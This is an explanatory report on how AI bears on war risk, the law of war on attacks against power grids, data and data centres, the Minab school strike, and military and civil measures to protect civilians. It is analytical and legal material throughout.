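Wars can start because leaders misjudge the other side's capabilities or intentions. If AI gives them a more accurate picture, it could make them less likely to attack out of fear. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* makes this argument and reports a 2023 experiment in which 29 people, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional state in a crisis with a nuclear rival. Only one of the two groups received information about how much the rival used AI.

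The groups' first responses did not differ to a statistically significant degree. Most players in both groups combined several tools, such as diplomacy and economic pressure, and many looked for ways to calm the situation. But with about 15 players in each group, the shares choosing a given response might have to differ by some 35 percentage points to be significant, so the game could easily have missed a smaller effect. It also tested only how people react to a rival's AI, so it doesn't show what happens when they take advice from their own.

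CSIS adds that software trained on past events should rarely predict war, because war is rare. This would help prevent false alarms, but the software might also miss a real attack. The argument applies better to statistical warning systems than to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about wars that never happened.

The benefit would disappear if each side used AI to blind the other, because a state is more dangerous to fight when it can't tell whether it is under nuclear attack. CSIS warns that destroying a rival's information networks could trigger an automatic nuclear response system like the one the Soviet Union built.

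Stronger defences could also discourage war. If AI helps a country intercept most drones and close security gaps in its networks, an enemy has less to gain from attacking its power grid. But a state that fears its nuclear missiles will no longer get through may build more of them, or feel pressure to fire early. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Protecting substations and hospitals carries much less of this risk, because it doesn't threaten anyone's ability to retaliate.

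### Why do probability estimates differ so much?

A catastrophe usually requires several things to happen, so small disagreements about the probability of each can compound into a large disagreement about the overall risk. The table shows this with illustrative figures for a great-power war that causes an outage of more than a month.

| Step | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great-power war starts in a given year | 0.2% | 2% | 10 |
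| The war includes attacks on home infrastructure | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Those attacks cause an outage beyond a month | 5% | 50% | 10 |
| All three happen | 0.001% | 0.5% | 500 |

Plausible estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 500. Over 30 years, the low figure gives a 0.03% chance and the high one about 14%. A government would be reckless to ignore a 14% risk, though it might reasonably ignore one of 0.03%.

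The historical record can't settle the likelihood of the first step, a great-power war. If the chance of one were 0.2% a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would be 85%. At 2% a year, it would still be 20%. If the Korean War counts as a great-power war, there has been one since 1945, or a little over 1% a year. The past eight decades also may not be a good guide to the next one.

The later steps depend on how they are defined and on each other. "An outage beyond a month" could mean one city or a whole country. If a war goes badly enough that one side attacks the other's home grid, that side may also keep attacking until the grid fails. Using the chance of a long outage in limited wars to estimate the chance in an unlimited one will make the result too low.

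Better evidence on one step would help but still leave wide uncertainty. Even if everyone agreed on the yearly chance of great-power war, the remaining estimates would span a 50-fold range. The estimate for a long outage may be the easiest to improve, because engineers can count spare transformers and test how quickly crews restore a grid, while no similar test is possible for the decision to start a war.

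AI's contribution is even harder to see. If AI made each of the three steps 25% more likely, the overall risk would almost double, but that increase would be undetectable within a 500-fold range. The available evidence therefore couldn't show whether AI nearly doubles the danger or leaves it unchanged.

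## What does the law of war protect, and where is it weak?

The law of war bans attacks on civilian infrastructure, but an attacker may lawfully hit a power station, bridge or data centre that helps the enemy's armed forces, provided the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. The law is weak against slow harm, such as disease after a long blackout, because planners can easily underestimate it. Enforcement is also weak, and the four senior Russians for whom the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants in 2024 over attacks on Ukraine's power grid are all still free.

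The rules are older than modern AI, and states are still discussing special ones for autonomous weapons.

### When is infrastructure a lawful target?

Most of the rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Russia, Ukraine, China, Britain and France are parties to it, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey are not. The treaty's basic targeting rules still bind states that never joined, because they are also customary law.

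Article 48 requires the parties to a war to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". All other objects are civilian. If there is doubt about a place that civilians normally use, such as a school, Article 52(3) requires the attacker to presume that it is civilian.

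Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* stresses that an attacker must apply these tests to each object separately. Tanks crossing one bridge don't make the next bridge a target, and the first bridge becomes civilian again once the army stops using it and has no plans to return. The number of civilians who depend on an object makes no difference at this stage. A power plant that supplies a military headquarters can pass both tests even if almost all its electricity goes to homes.

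The ICRC and the American military start from different assumptions about power grids. The ICRC, as quoted by Newsday, considers the parts of energy systems that provide essential services to civilians "in principle civilian objects". The American military's law of war manual treats power stations as generally important enough to a state's armed forces to be military targets, according to the Ukrainian human rights group Center for Civil Liberties. Neither position makes a whole grid a lawful target, but a planner who starts from the American position will probably look for less evidence that each station is a military target.

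Attacking an object that passes both tests may still be unlawful. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and Article 57 also requires attackers to take precautions. Article 58 requires defenders, as far as feasible, to keep military objectives away from civilians.

### What gets extra protection?

Article 54 protects objects that civilians need to survive, such as food stores, crops and drinking-water plants. An attacker may not destroy them to deny civilians food or water. The exceptions are supplies that only the enemy's forces use and objects that directly support military action. Attacking an object that supports military action is still unlawful if it would probably leave civilians with so little food or water that they starve or have to move away.

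Kuwait gets about 90% of its drinking water from desalination, and Iran attacked desalination plants there after the ceasefire collapsed in the summer of 2026. Article 54 doesn't bind Iran as a treaty rule, but the ICRC considers its ban generally customary. The United States accepts that starving civilians is illegal but doesn't accept every part of the article as customary law.

Article 54's list of examples doesn't include electricity. The list is open-ended, so a lawyer could argue that it also covers a power line feeding a city's only water pumps, but an attacker could dispute that.

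The Geneva Conventions themselves, which every state has joined, protect hospitals. A hospital loses this protection only if someone uses it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, and normally only after a warning and time to stop. This rule covers attacks on the hospital itself, but if an attacker bombs a substation and the hospital loses power, only the proportionality rule covers the harm to patients.

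Article 56 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear plant loses this protection only if its electricity gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations and attacking it is the only feasible way to end that support. States that are not party to the treaty need only take "particular care" when attacking these sites.

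The article doesn't mention distant substations that power a reactor's cooling, such as the one Russian drones flew near in November. An attacker would still have to count a foreseeable release of radiation as civilian harm.

### A substation that serves a base and a city

Suppose a substation supplies an air base and a city of one million people. An attacker planning an offensive wants to ground the base's aircraft. Without the substation, the base can't operate for the two days it takes engineers to connect generators.

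The substation is probably a military objective, because the base uses its electricity and disabling the base for two days would help the offensive. If the base already had generators running, the substation might not meet the second test.

To assess proportionality, the table uses the peacetime rate of roughly ten deaths per million person-days without power, which is probably too low for a war.

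| Expected outage | Expected deaths in the city | Military gain | Likely legal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 2 or 3 | Up to 6 hours without the base | Probably lawful if the timing matters |
| 3 days | 30 | 2 days without the base | Depends on how important the offensive is |
| 90 days | 900 | 2 days without the base | Probably excessive |

The military gain stops growing after the second day, but civilian deaths keep rising. A 90-day outage is therefore much harder to justify than a three-day one, even though the attacker hits the same substation for the same reason. Lawyers could still disagree about the middle row, because the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable for grounding a given number of aircraft.

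An attack that causes proportionate harm can still be unlawful if the attacker fails to take feasible precautions. If cutting the line to the base is feasible and would ground the aircraft just as well, the attacker has to do that instead of cutting the city's supply. If grounding the aircraft requires attacking the substation, damaging switches that crews can replace in a day is better than destroying a transformer that takes a year to build.

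The answer also depends on earlier attacks. A grid with spare capacity may lose a substation without a blackout, but after a winter of bombing, losing the same substation could leave the city without power for weeks. An attacker who carried out that bombing could hardly claim the blackout was unforeseeable.

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that foreseeable deaths, injuries and physical damage count as harm even when they are indirect, but mere inconvenience doesn't. Lawyers haven't settled whether the loss of a service counts by itself. On the narrow view, if a three-day blackout affects a million people and causes 30 deaths, the deaths and any injuries or damage count, but the loss of power doesn't.

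### Do AI forecasts raise the standard?

A commander has to consider only the harm that was foreseeable at the time. If staff can only guess how long a blackout will last, the commander has a lot of discretion, and Geairon argues that AI forecasts reduce it. If the software predicts a long outage and identifies the hospitals that will lose power, the commander can't later say that nobody could have known. The legal rule stays the same, but the commander has to take more care because more harm is foreseeable.

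A forecast can also reveal an ambiguity in the treaty that a vague estimate hides. The treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" but doesn't specify whether this means the most likely harm or the average across possible outcomes. Suppose a forecast gives an 80% chance of a one-day outage that would kill 10 people and a 20% chance of a 90-day outage that would kill 900. The most likely toll is 10 deaths, but the average is 188. A commander who considered only the most likely toll would ignore the longer outage, which accounts for 180 of those 188 deaths.

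A commander probably could not avoid the problem by choosing not to run the model if the army has one and there is time to use it, because Article 57 requires commanders to do everything feasible to check the target and to take all feasible precautions to limit harm. An army without such software would have less information and might lawfully make a cruder estimate.

Geairon herself replies that harm missing from the data also drops out of the legal calculation, without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter. Some harm is also hard to put into numbers. A strike near a school may close it for months and take away a shelter and meeting place, but a model built to count casualties would show none of this.

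If a model leaves out some kinds of harm, its low forecast could help the commander argue in court that the mistake was honest. AI forecasts should raise the standard commanders must meet for harm the software can predict, but they may weaken protection against other harm unless officers have to check for what the model leaves out. Courts have not yet tested this argument.

### Is data an object?

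Burning a civilian pension office's paper files is an attack on civilian objects, but it is unclear whether deleting the same records from a server is one too. Article 52 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines civilian objects only as objects that aren't military objectives, which doesn't settle whether data is an object. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) notes that the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, doesn't define "object" either. By 2024, Russian hackers had used more than 15 types of data-wiping program in the war in Ukraine.

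Lawyers who take the narrow view say an object has to be something people can see and touch. On that view, deleting the pension register breaks the rule only if it also causes injury or physical damage. Supporters of the broad view reply that the pensioner loses the same record whether or not anything physical is damaged.

But treating all data as objects could go too far, because deleting an enemy propaganda video might then be an unlawful attack. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12*, a worked case from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre, therefore considers military data, essential civilian data and propaganda separately. Protecting essential civilian data would cover pension and property registers without making every deleted file a potential war crime, but states haven't agreed on this approach.

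A second dispute concerns what counts as an "attack", since many targeting rules apply only to attacks. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* reports disagreement over whether an operation that only manipulates data qualifies. An intruder who secretly changed the ownership records of a thousand houses could do great harm to a state without clearly breaking these rules.

### When may an army attack a data centre?

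A data centre's building and servers are certainly objects under the law of war. By October 2026, attacks on data centres in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine had been reported (Hall, 2026, *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets*). A centre that runs an army's targeting software or stores its intelligence is a military objective if disabling it offers a definite military advantage, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel files is not.

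Iran said it hit Amazon's data centres to learn what they did for the enemy's armed forces. That reason can't justify the attack, because an attacker has to establish military use beforehand. Just Security's analysis found no public evidence that any armed force used these centres, and suggests that the United States would probably keep its most sensitive work elsewhere. If there was no military use and none was planned, the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) also warns that such strikes risk being indiscriminate.

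Some military lawyers argue that a data centre can be a target because of its expected military use, even if no army uses it yet. Alcala and Nasu make this argument in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), and think a contract for military use, or computers powerful enough to run battlefield simulations, could be evidence of that expected use. Under Just Security's analysis, the contract itself carries no weight, and the test is what the particular building does or will do.

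The stricter view is more convincing. Armed forces rent computing from the same few companies as everyone else, so a test based on contracts or computing power could expose a large share of the world's data centres to attack. Alcala and Nasu add an important limit: destroying one server may offer no real advantage if the army has the same data elsewhere.

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers, 50 used by the army and 950 by banks and clinics. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as the military objective, so they don't count damage to the 950 servers as civilian harm. The ICRC does. Foreseeable patient deaths from the clinics losing their records count under both views, but attackers rarely know which services a data centre hosts, because its operator keeps that secret.

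### Can an attacker bomb the industry that pays for a war?

A refinery that makes fuel for tanks is a military objective, but an oil terminal that only exports is more controversial. The United States says an attacker may hit objects that support an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, including industries whose revenue pays for the war. Most states and legal scholars reject this, since almost any profitable business pays taxes that help fund an army.

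In July 2026, Ukraine attacked two warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, killing eight workers. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied parts for drones and navigation equipment. Whether they were lawful targets depends on what they stocked and who received it. If they regularly sent such parts to the armed forces, they could be lawful targets even without the American theory. If they only stocked ordinary electronics that someone might one day put in a drone, they were civilian.

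Hurting the economy to push a government towards peace is not usually considered a military advantage. An arbitration commission blurred this point in 2005, in a case about Ethiopia's bombing of an Eritrean power station. It reasoned that effective pressure to end a war was an evident military advantage. Taken literally, that reasoning would justify bombing whatever the enemy's population would find hardest to lose.

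### A civilian with an AI hacking tool

Under Article 51(3), civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance from 2009, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or protected people or objects, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against another. An act causes harm directly if it does so in one causal step or as an integral part of a concrete and coordinated operation. Someone who plants a bomb therefore takes a direct part, but someone who only assembles its components does not.

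*Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) applies this test to volunteer hackers. A volunteer who gets a chatbot to write an attack program and then launches it takes a direct part in hostilities, as does one who approves each step an AI agent proposes. The hard case is a volunteer who starts a group of AI agents with instructions to disrupt a military supplier's network, then leaves them to choose, over the next hours or days, which computers to attack, which flaws to exploit and when.

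Saito and colleagues argue that the guidance would class this volunteer with people who design or make weapons, who don't take a direct part in hostilities. They reject the comparison with a landmine, because the person who lays a mine fixes in advance what will set it off. The guidance's wording does leave a gap, but a court might well decide that choosing an enemy network and launching an attack on it is direct enough. Saito and colleagues know of no such case in the Russia–Ukraine war.

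It is harder to settle how long the enemy may lawfully attack the volunteer. If the volunteer spends ten minutes on the instructions and the agents work for three days, the period could be ten minutes or three days. Many people could be at risk, since the Telegram channel of Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" had about 300,000 subscribers within weeks of its launch in 2022. The length of this period doesn't affect whether an ordinary court can prosecute the volunteer for hacking.

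### Was the strike on Minab a crime?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States hasn't joined the treaty but accepts a duty to verify. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* concludes that the United States probably broke this rule at Minab by relying on an outdated target file. The targeted building had been a school for about ten years, and nobody was preventing American forces from checking.

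A high pace of attacks is a poor excuse here. What is feasible depends on the time available, and a unit under fire may have only seconds, but the school was a fixed building and the campaign had been planned for months or years. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) warn in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that if armies get used to AI-generated target lists and very fast campaigns, a check that once seemed basic may come to seem impractical.

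Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) argues that the duty to verify should cover the AI system as well as the target. Human approval of a strike isn't enough if unreliable software has filtered the information the person sees. An officer can't inspect a program's code during a campaign, so in practice the armed forces would have to test the software beforehand and tell users what it doesn't check. Article 36 already requires legal reviews of new weapons and methods of warfare, but lawyers disagree about whether it covers decision-support software.

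Breaking the duty to verify isn't necessarily a war crime. The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilian objects, and an officer who honestly believed the school was a barracks lacked that intention, even if the belief was careless. The International Criminal Court, which applies the statute, also has no obvious jurisdiction, since neither the United States nor Iran is a member. *When Intelligence Fails* argues that prosecution has a better chance under US military law, which punishes negligent failure to perform a duty.

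Later reports could make the case more serious. A former American intelligence analyst said in a Sky documentary that staff had repeatedly warned superiors about records that had gone years without review, although internal rules required a check every three to five years. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on data known to be outdated is arguably reckless. International courts have sometimes treated recklessness as enough for a war crime, but the ICC probably would not. A prosecutor would also need to show that the person who approved the strike knew about the warnings.

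AI can make that harder to prove. At Minab, an intelligence agency had labelled the building, and Central Command officers reportedly turned that label into coordinates. A military lawyer working from the same label would have seen a lawful target. If Maven then displayed the building alongside data from many other sources, each person could say they had trusted someone else's work or the software. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that responsibility remains but becomes harder to attribute. Software could also make responsibility easier to trace than it was with paper and radio, if it recorded what each officer saw and clicked, and if the armed forces gave investigators those records.

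### The warrants over Ukraine's grid

The ICC's cases over attacks on Ukraine's power grid don't depend on tracing the use of AI. In March 2024 its judges issued warrants for Sergei Kobylash, who commanded Russia's long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who commanded its Black Sea Fleet. That June the court announced two more, for the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov (ICC, *Situation in Ukraine*, 2024). All four cases concern missile strikes on power plants and substations between 10 October 2022 and 9 March 2023.

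ICC's *Sergei Ivanovich Kobylash* lists three charges against Kobylash: directing attacks at civilian objects, causing excessive civilian harm, and the crime against humanity of inhumane acts. The other three suspects face the same charges. Prosecutors can use the first two charges together because one applies if a site was civilian and the other if it was a military objective. If a substation was civilian, the attack itself was unlawful. For sites that may have been military objectives, RFE/RL's *ICC Issues Arrest Warrants For Russia's Ex-Defense Minister Shoigu, Top General Gerasimov* reports that the judges found reasonable grounds to believe the expected civilian harm was "clearly excessive".

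The International Criminal Court has issued four arrest warrants over strikes on Ukraine's energy system, which Russia says is a legitimate military target. The judges needed only reasonable grounds to issue them, but a conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The court can't hold a full trial without the accused present, and Russia won't hand them over. In November 2026 the Ukrainian diplomat Andriy Melnyk was still urging the court's member states to carry out these warrants and two others, including the one for Vladimir Putin.

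There is little precedent for a conviction. A tribunal found the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić guilty over the 1995 rocket attacks on Zagreb, but no international court has convicted anyone for bombing a national power grid.

The ICC may also have trouble continuing its work. On 9 October 2026 the United States, which had already sanctioned many of the court's judges individually, imposed sanctions on the whole court. The sanctions will prohibit transactions with the court after a six-month grace period (Sukhov, 2026, *US sanctions court that seeks to arrest Putin, prompts backlash*). From April 2027, a bank or software company that serves the court could face American penalties. The foreign ministers of eight countries, including Germany, Japan and Britain, said this would significantly affect the court's work.

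## What can armed forces and cities do to reduce the damage?

Armed forces can reduce the damage by keeping their target files current, working out what depends on a site before they hit it, and striking no faster than their reviewers can check each target. Cities can warn and shelter people, store spare parts, and give hospitals and water pumps their own power. Air-raid alerts in Ukraine have the best-measured effect. Researchers estimated that for every 100 civilians killed or injured early in the war, another 35 to 45 escaped harm because people responded to the alerts. The evidence for the military measures is much weaker, partly because the United States dismantled most of its programme before anyone had measured what it achieved.

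### How can an armed force avoid harming civilians?

Civilian harm mitigation is what armed forces do to foresee, reduce, investigate and repair harm to civilians. It includes lawful harm, so it goes further than the legal duty to take precautions. For example, if planners want to bomb an enemy drone warehouse next to a pumping station, mitigation includes trying to reduce the harm to civilians from damage to the station, even if the strike is lawful.

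Armed forces and cities can start with the no-strike list, which names places such as hospitals, schools and waterworks. It should include a pumping station, for example, or a school that opened last year in one wing of a warehouse, because the list protects only places that somebody has added.

Next, a civilian environment team maps who lives nearby and which services run through the area. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* explains that commanders need these maps to anticipate the knock-on effects of a strike. The team might find that a cable along the warehouse wall powers the pumps that supply 80,000 people with drinking water. Planners could then choose a smaller bomb or aim at the far end of the building.

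A red team argues against a proposed strike. Its members did not choose the target, and they look for innocent explanations of the evidence, for example that men seen loading crates are grocers. People who have spent a week building a case tend to read new evidence as confirming it, so someone else has to raise the objections.

All of this takes time, and a headquarters can protect that time by limiting the pace of strikes. If reviewers must spend at least half an hour on each target's file, 20 of them working 12-hour shifts can clear up to 480 targets a day. That is less than half the number American forces hit on the first day in Iran, but close to the most they hit on any later day. A commander could exempt urgent targets, such as a missile launcher about to fire, and apply the limit to targets that can wait, such as buildings.

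After a strike, a harm assessment cell collects reports from residents, aid groups and the military's own cameras, and decides whether the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. The military should use the cell's findings to correct the files and procedures that led to the mistake. Repair can mean paying the injured or helping engineers get damaged pumps running again.

### What happened to the Pentagon's programme?

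In 2022, after press reports about botched air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon set out to make these tools routine. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program* (2026) reports that by early 2025 the Pentagon had just under 200 people on the work, at a cost of about $80 million a year, which is roughly the price of 40 Tomahawk missiles.

The programme was behind schedule even then. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the programme had mostly completed seven of its 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other four. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024.

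Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then asked the military's top commanders whether to cut it. Defense One reports that nine chose the mildest option, a 65% staff cut, while two rejected every option and asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification". Hegseth made deep cuts anyway. When the Iran war began, about two dozen people remained, some of them part-time. Central Command had only one of its 16 specialists left, although it had said it needed at least nine.

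The Army also stopped paying for a shared database of civilian harm that was months from its first use. In May 2026 the inspector general concluded that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives and might be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. The Pentagon's policy chief partly agreed but rejected the recommendation to write a compliance plan.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that current and former officials told ProPublica the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the previous year. At Minab, a fully staffed team would have had a better chance of noticing the school. But the target file had been wrong for years, and the programme had not corrected it by the end of 2024, when the team was close to full strength. Nobody has shown that the staff lost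 in the cuts would have caught the error in time.

Yemen is another possible test. Central Command used red teams and civilian environment analysts in its earlier strikes on the Houthi movement there. In the spring 2025 campaign, while the cuts were under way, American strikes killed 153 civilians by the Pentagon's count, most of them in two attacks. A fair comparison would have to account for how many targets each campaign struck and how close they were to civilians.

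The effect on investigations is easier to see. In a Senate hearing, Admiral Cooper said his command had not looked into public reports of nearly 40 strikes on Iranian schools and hospitals. Five days later, he told the House that his team had assessed them over the weekend and that only Minab matched an American strike. Just Security says this account contradicts other reporting from Iran. If one in 20 of the 13,000 American targets led to an allegation, and each allegation took one investigator two weeks, the 650 cases would occupy 16 investigators for about a year and a half, or one investigator for 25 years.

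Even a restored programme would struggle with such numbers, because its designers planned for counterinsurgency, with few strikes and time to examine each. A Pentagon-commissioned study concluded that a large war may require assessing harm across whole areas instead of incident by incident. Area-wide assessment would show commanders where something is going wrong, but a family seeking payment for a destroyed house would still need someone to examine the strike that hit it. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the American retreat has already left victims without repair or amends.

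The programme may partly return. In April 2026 the policy chief proposed rebuilding it with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders agreed. But the Pentagon had estimated in 2024 that it needed $72.8 million for the work, and Congress provided $11.6 million for 2026. The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 appears to contain no dedicated funding.

Other countries have continued working to protect civilians in war. The Netherlands began reforms after its 2015 air strike on Hawija in Iraq killed at least 85 civilians, and set up an international contact group with the United States. No American delegation attended when the group met at NATO headquarters in September 2026 (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

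### What has Congress proposed?

The most detailed proposals are in the US Senate's version of the annual defence bill. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the bill would require that commanders be able to supervise and stop any autonomous weapon or AI targeting system. The Pentagon would have to test such systems in realistic conditions, record their failures, and train staff to question and override them. The House version is less strict, but it would extend the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy to software that recommends targets.

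Neither version limits the pace of strikes. The Senate proposals also don't systematically require the Pentagon to assess how an AI system could affect civilians before using it, or to review strikes afterwards for harm that AI contributed to. Without these requirements, the proposed record of failures might have missed Minab, because software that correctly displays an outdated file has not malfunctioned.

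A separate bill by Senator Mark Kelly would write a civilian-harm office into law, which would make the office harder for a defence secretary to close.

The Senate committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The House passed its bill on 22 July, largely along party lines. The two chambers normally negotiate a joint text and vote on it in December or January, so the final rules could differ from both bills.

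### Does any armed force use AI to protect civilians?

American forces have built AI tools for protecting civilians and tried them in exercises, but no public evidence shows that these tools have reduced harm in combat. *How Iran, Anthropic-DoD Dispute Show the Need for Protective AI*, a Just Security article by a former member of the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, proposes several uses, including continuously updated no-strike lists, models of how damage would spread from a dual-use site, and faster assessments after a strike.

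Suppose 800 displaced people move into an empty warehouse. Software that compares this week's satellite images with last month's might flag new tents and a water truck, and phone data might show hundreds of people sleeping there. This would warn planners that the building is occupied before they approve a strike based on a file that still lists it as a warehouse.

The same system could also mislead armed forces. If the phone network is down, the warehouse looks empty even when people are inside, and the system misses small children because they don't carry phones. An army could also use the data to hunt people, so civilians may have good reason not to want it collected.

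Planners can check forecasts of power cuts, unlike most predictions in war. If the software predicted that a strike would cut power for six hours but the outage lasted nine days, the army could correct the model before the next strike. To do this, it would have to keep monitoring the city after the attack had served its military purpose.

The most specific evidence comes from the Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The centre built a layer for Maven that puts information about civilians on the same map as the targets. It also developed an AI assistant that cut the time staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97% when they tried it in a Scarlet Dragon exercise.

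The centre reported this figure itself, from an exercise in which nobody was really sheltering in the buildings. The figure measures speed and does not include an error rate. Three army corps asked for access to improved versions, but by the end of September 2025 the centre had shrunk from about 40 people to nine.

Central Command reportedly expanded AI checks on intelligence after Minab, which is the closest that AI for protecting civilians has come to use in combat, but the command has published no results. Spending suggests that such work has been a low priority. The Pentagon planned to spend more than $13 billion on AI in 2026, and Just Security could identify no programme or funding dedicated to protecting civilians with it. The centre that built the prototypes used to cost $7 million a year, about 0.05% of the planned AI spending.

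### What if the attacker wants to harm civilians?

All these tools assume that the attacker would rather spare civilians. McAvoy and colleagues, in their November 2026 study of six conflicts for the Norwegian Refugee Council, found that in many cases the civilian population was itself the target. They list seven causes of harm:

- weaknesses in military planning
- too broad a view of what counts as a military target
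- heavy explosives in populated areas
- sieges
- double-tap strikes on rescuers
- retaliation against infrastructure
- a deliberate wish to make civilians suffer

Better procedures can help a great deal with the first of these, somewhat with the next two, and little with the other four, which are mostly choices that commanders or governments make knowing the consequences.

If 60% of the harm in a war were deliberate and better procedures halved the rest, total harm would fall by only 20%, even if every party adopted them. The true share of deliberate harm is unknown and varies between wars. Some attackers could even use the tools to increase the harm, because a map of which hospitals depend on a substation also shows where one missile would hurt the most people.

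The study's recommendations fall into four groups, some more convincing than others given its own finding. Strengthening harm mitigation in planning and operations helps mainly when forces already want to avoid harm or their allies insist on it. It is still worth doing, because such forces can kill a great many people by mistake. Article 36's *EWIPA Implementation Toolkit* (2025), a guide for armed forces on explosive weapons in populated areas, likewise attributes current harm partly to inadequate mitigation and partly to some parties' disregard for civilians.

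Existing relationships offer more potential for reducing deliberate harm, because a state that supplies weapons, money or intelligence can make its support depend on how the recipient fights. This works only if the supplier is willing to lose influence or an ally, and the recipient can't easily replace the support. Russia builds its own attack drones, so outsiders can only restrict its supply of parts. The United Arab Emirates denies widespread reports that it arms Sudan's RSF, so it can hardly make any such support publicly conditional.

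Repairing damage helps civilians whatever the attacker intended, though a determined attacker can hit the same place again. Better documentation of attacks can later give prosecutors evidence of intent, for example by showing that strikes on a town's water supply followed a pattern. It can also show a supplier how its weapons are being used, but it doesn't protect anyone on the day of the attack.

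Jan Egeland, who heads the council, writes in the foreword that most of the suffering is foreseeable and preventable. But when an attacker causes harm deliberately, preventing it depends on stopping the attack or making it less effective.

### Warnings and shelters

Alerts and shelters protect civilians from both careless and deliberate attacks. David Van Dijcke, Austin Wright and Mark Polyak estimated the effect of alerts in Ukraine using phone location data, which showed how people moved after air-raid alerts in the first months of the invasion. People responded less strongly as the war went on. The researchers estimated that casualties would have been a further 8–15% lower if the response had stayed as strong as it was at first. These figures depend on a model of what would have happened without the alerts, but the effect is large.

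Cheap drones make this fatigue worse. An attacker who keeps a few in the air all night can keep a whole region under alert, and people who need to sleep and work will eventually ignore the alerts. Alerting only the threatened districts would help. If a region has ten districts and drones threaten two of them on an average night, district alerts would wake the average resident a fifth as often as regional ones. However, a drone could change course and reach a district that has had no warning.

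Finland has about 50,500 shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, because developers are legally required to include one in most large buildings. Many serve as storerooms or sports halls in peacetime, and owners have up to 72 hours to clear them, so they are better suited to a crisis that builds over weeks than to a surprise attack. Sweden has about 64,000 shelters, with room for about 7 million of its 10.6 million people.

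In Ukraine, many people shelter in metro stations and basements. They may have an hour to get there before a slow drone arrives but only a few minutes before a ballistic missile does, so a basement in their own building can be more useful than a deep station ten minutes away. Bedridden patients on upper floors cannot easily reach either when the lift has stopped.

### Spare parts, generators and concrete

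Spare equipment shortens outages. Suppose the loss of a large transformer would leave 100,000 people without power for 100 days while engineers found a replacement. At the peacetime rate of ten deaths per million person-days, about 100 people would die. A spare that crews could install in 20 days would reduce the deaths to about 20. Utilities keep few spares because a large transformer costs several million dollars and can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a spare built for a particular voltage may not fit elsewhere. One missile could also destroy both a transformer and a spare stored beside it.

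Hospitals and pumping stations need their own generators, but fuel is often harder to secure than the generators themselves. A generator producing 400 kilowatts burns roughly 100 litres of diesel an hour. Running it for three days takes 7,200 litres, which fits in an on-site tank. Running it through an 84-day outage, the average in Puerto Rico, takes about 200,000 litres, or seven large tanker loads that have to reach the site. Generators also need regular tests under full load. In the 2003 blackout, backup power reportedly failed at about half of New York's hospitals.

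Solar panels and batteries reduce the need for deliveries, but the panels produce least in a northern winter, when Ukraine needs power most. Large batteries can cover shorter gaps in supply. DTEK put the cost of its six battery sites at about €140 million, which is around €230 for each of the 600,000 homes they can supply for two hours.

Ukraine protects its substations at three levels. Sandbags and wire cages filled with stone stop fragments. Reinforced concrete around a transformer can stop a drone. A much heavier structure could withstand some missiles, but it is slow and expensive to build and must let in air to cool the transformer.

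Concrete around a transformer is valuable even if it stops only drones, because it forces the attacker to use scarcer weapons. In its attack of 3 November, Russia launched 17 drones for every ballistic missile. Outsiders cannot compare how often protected and unprotected transformers survived, because Ukraine keeps damage to its grid secret.

### How do Finland, Sweden and Ukraine prepare?

Finland plans for the possibility that trade could stop. The state and private companies hold about five months' worth of imported fuel and at least six months' worth of grain. The government advises households to prepare to manage on their own for three days.

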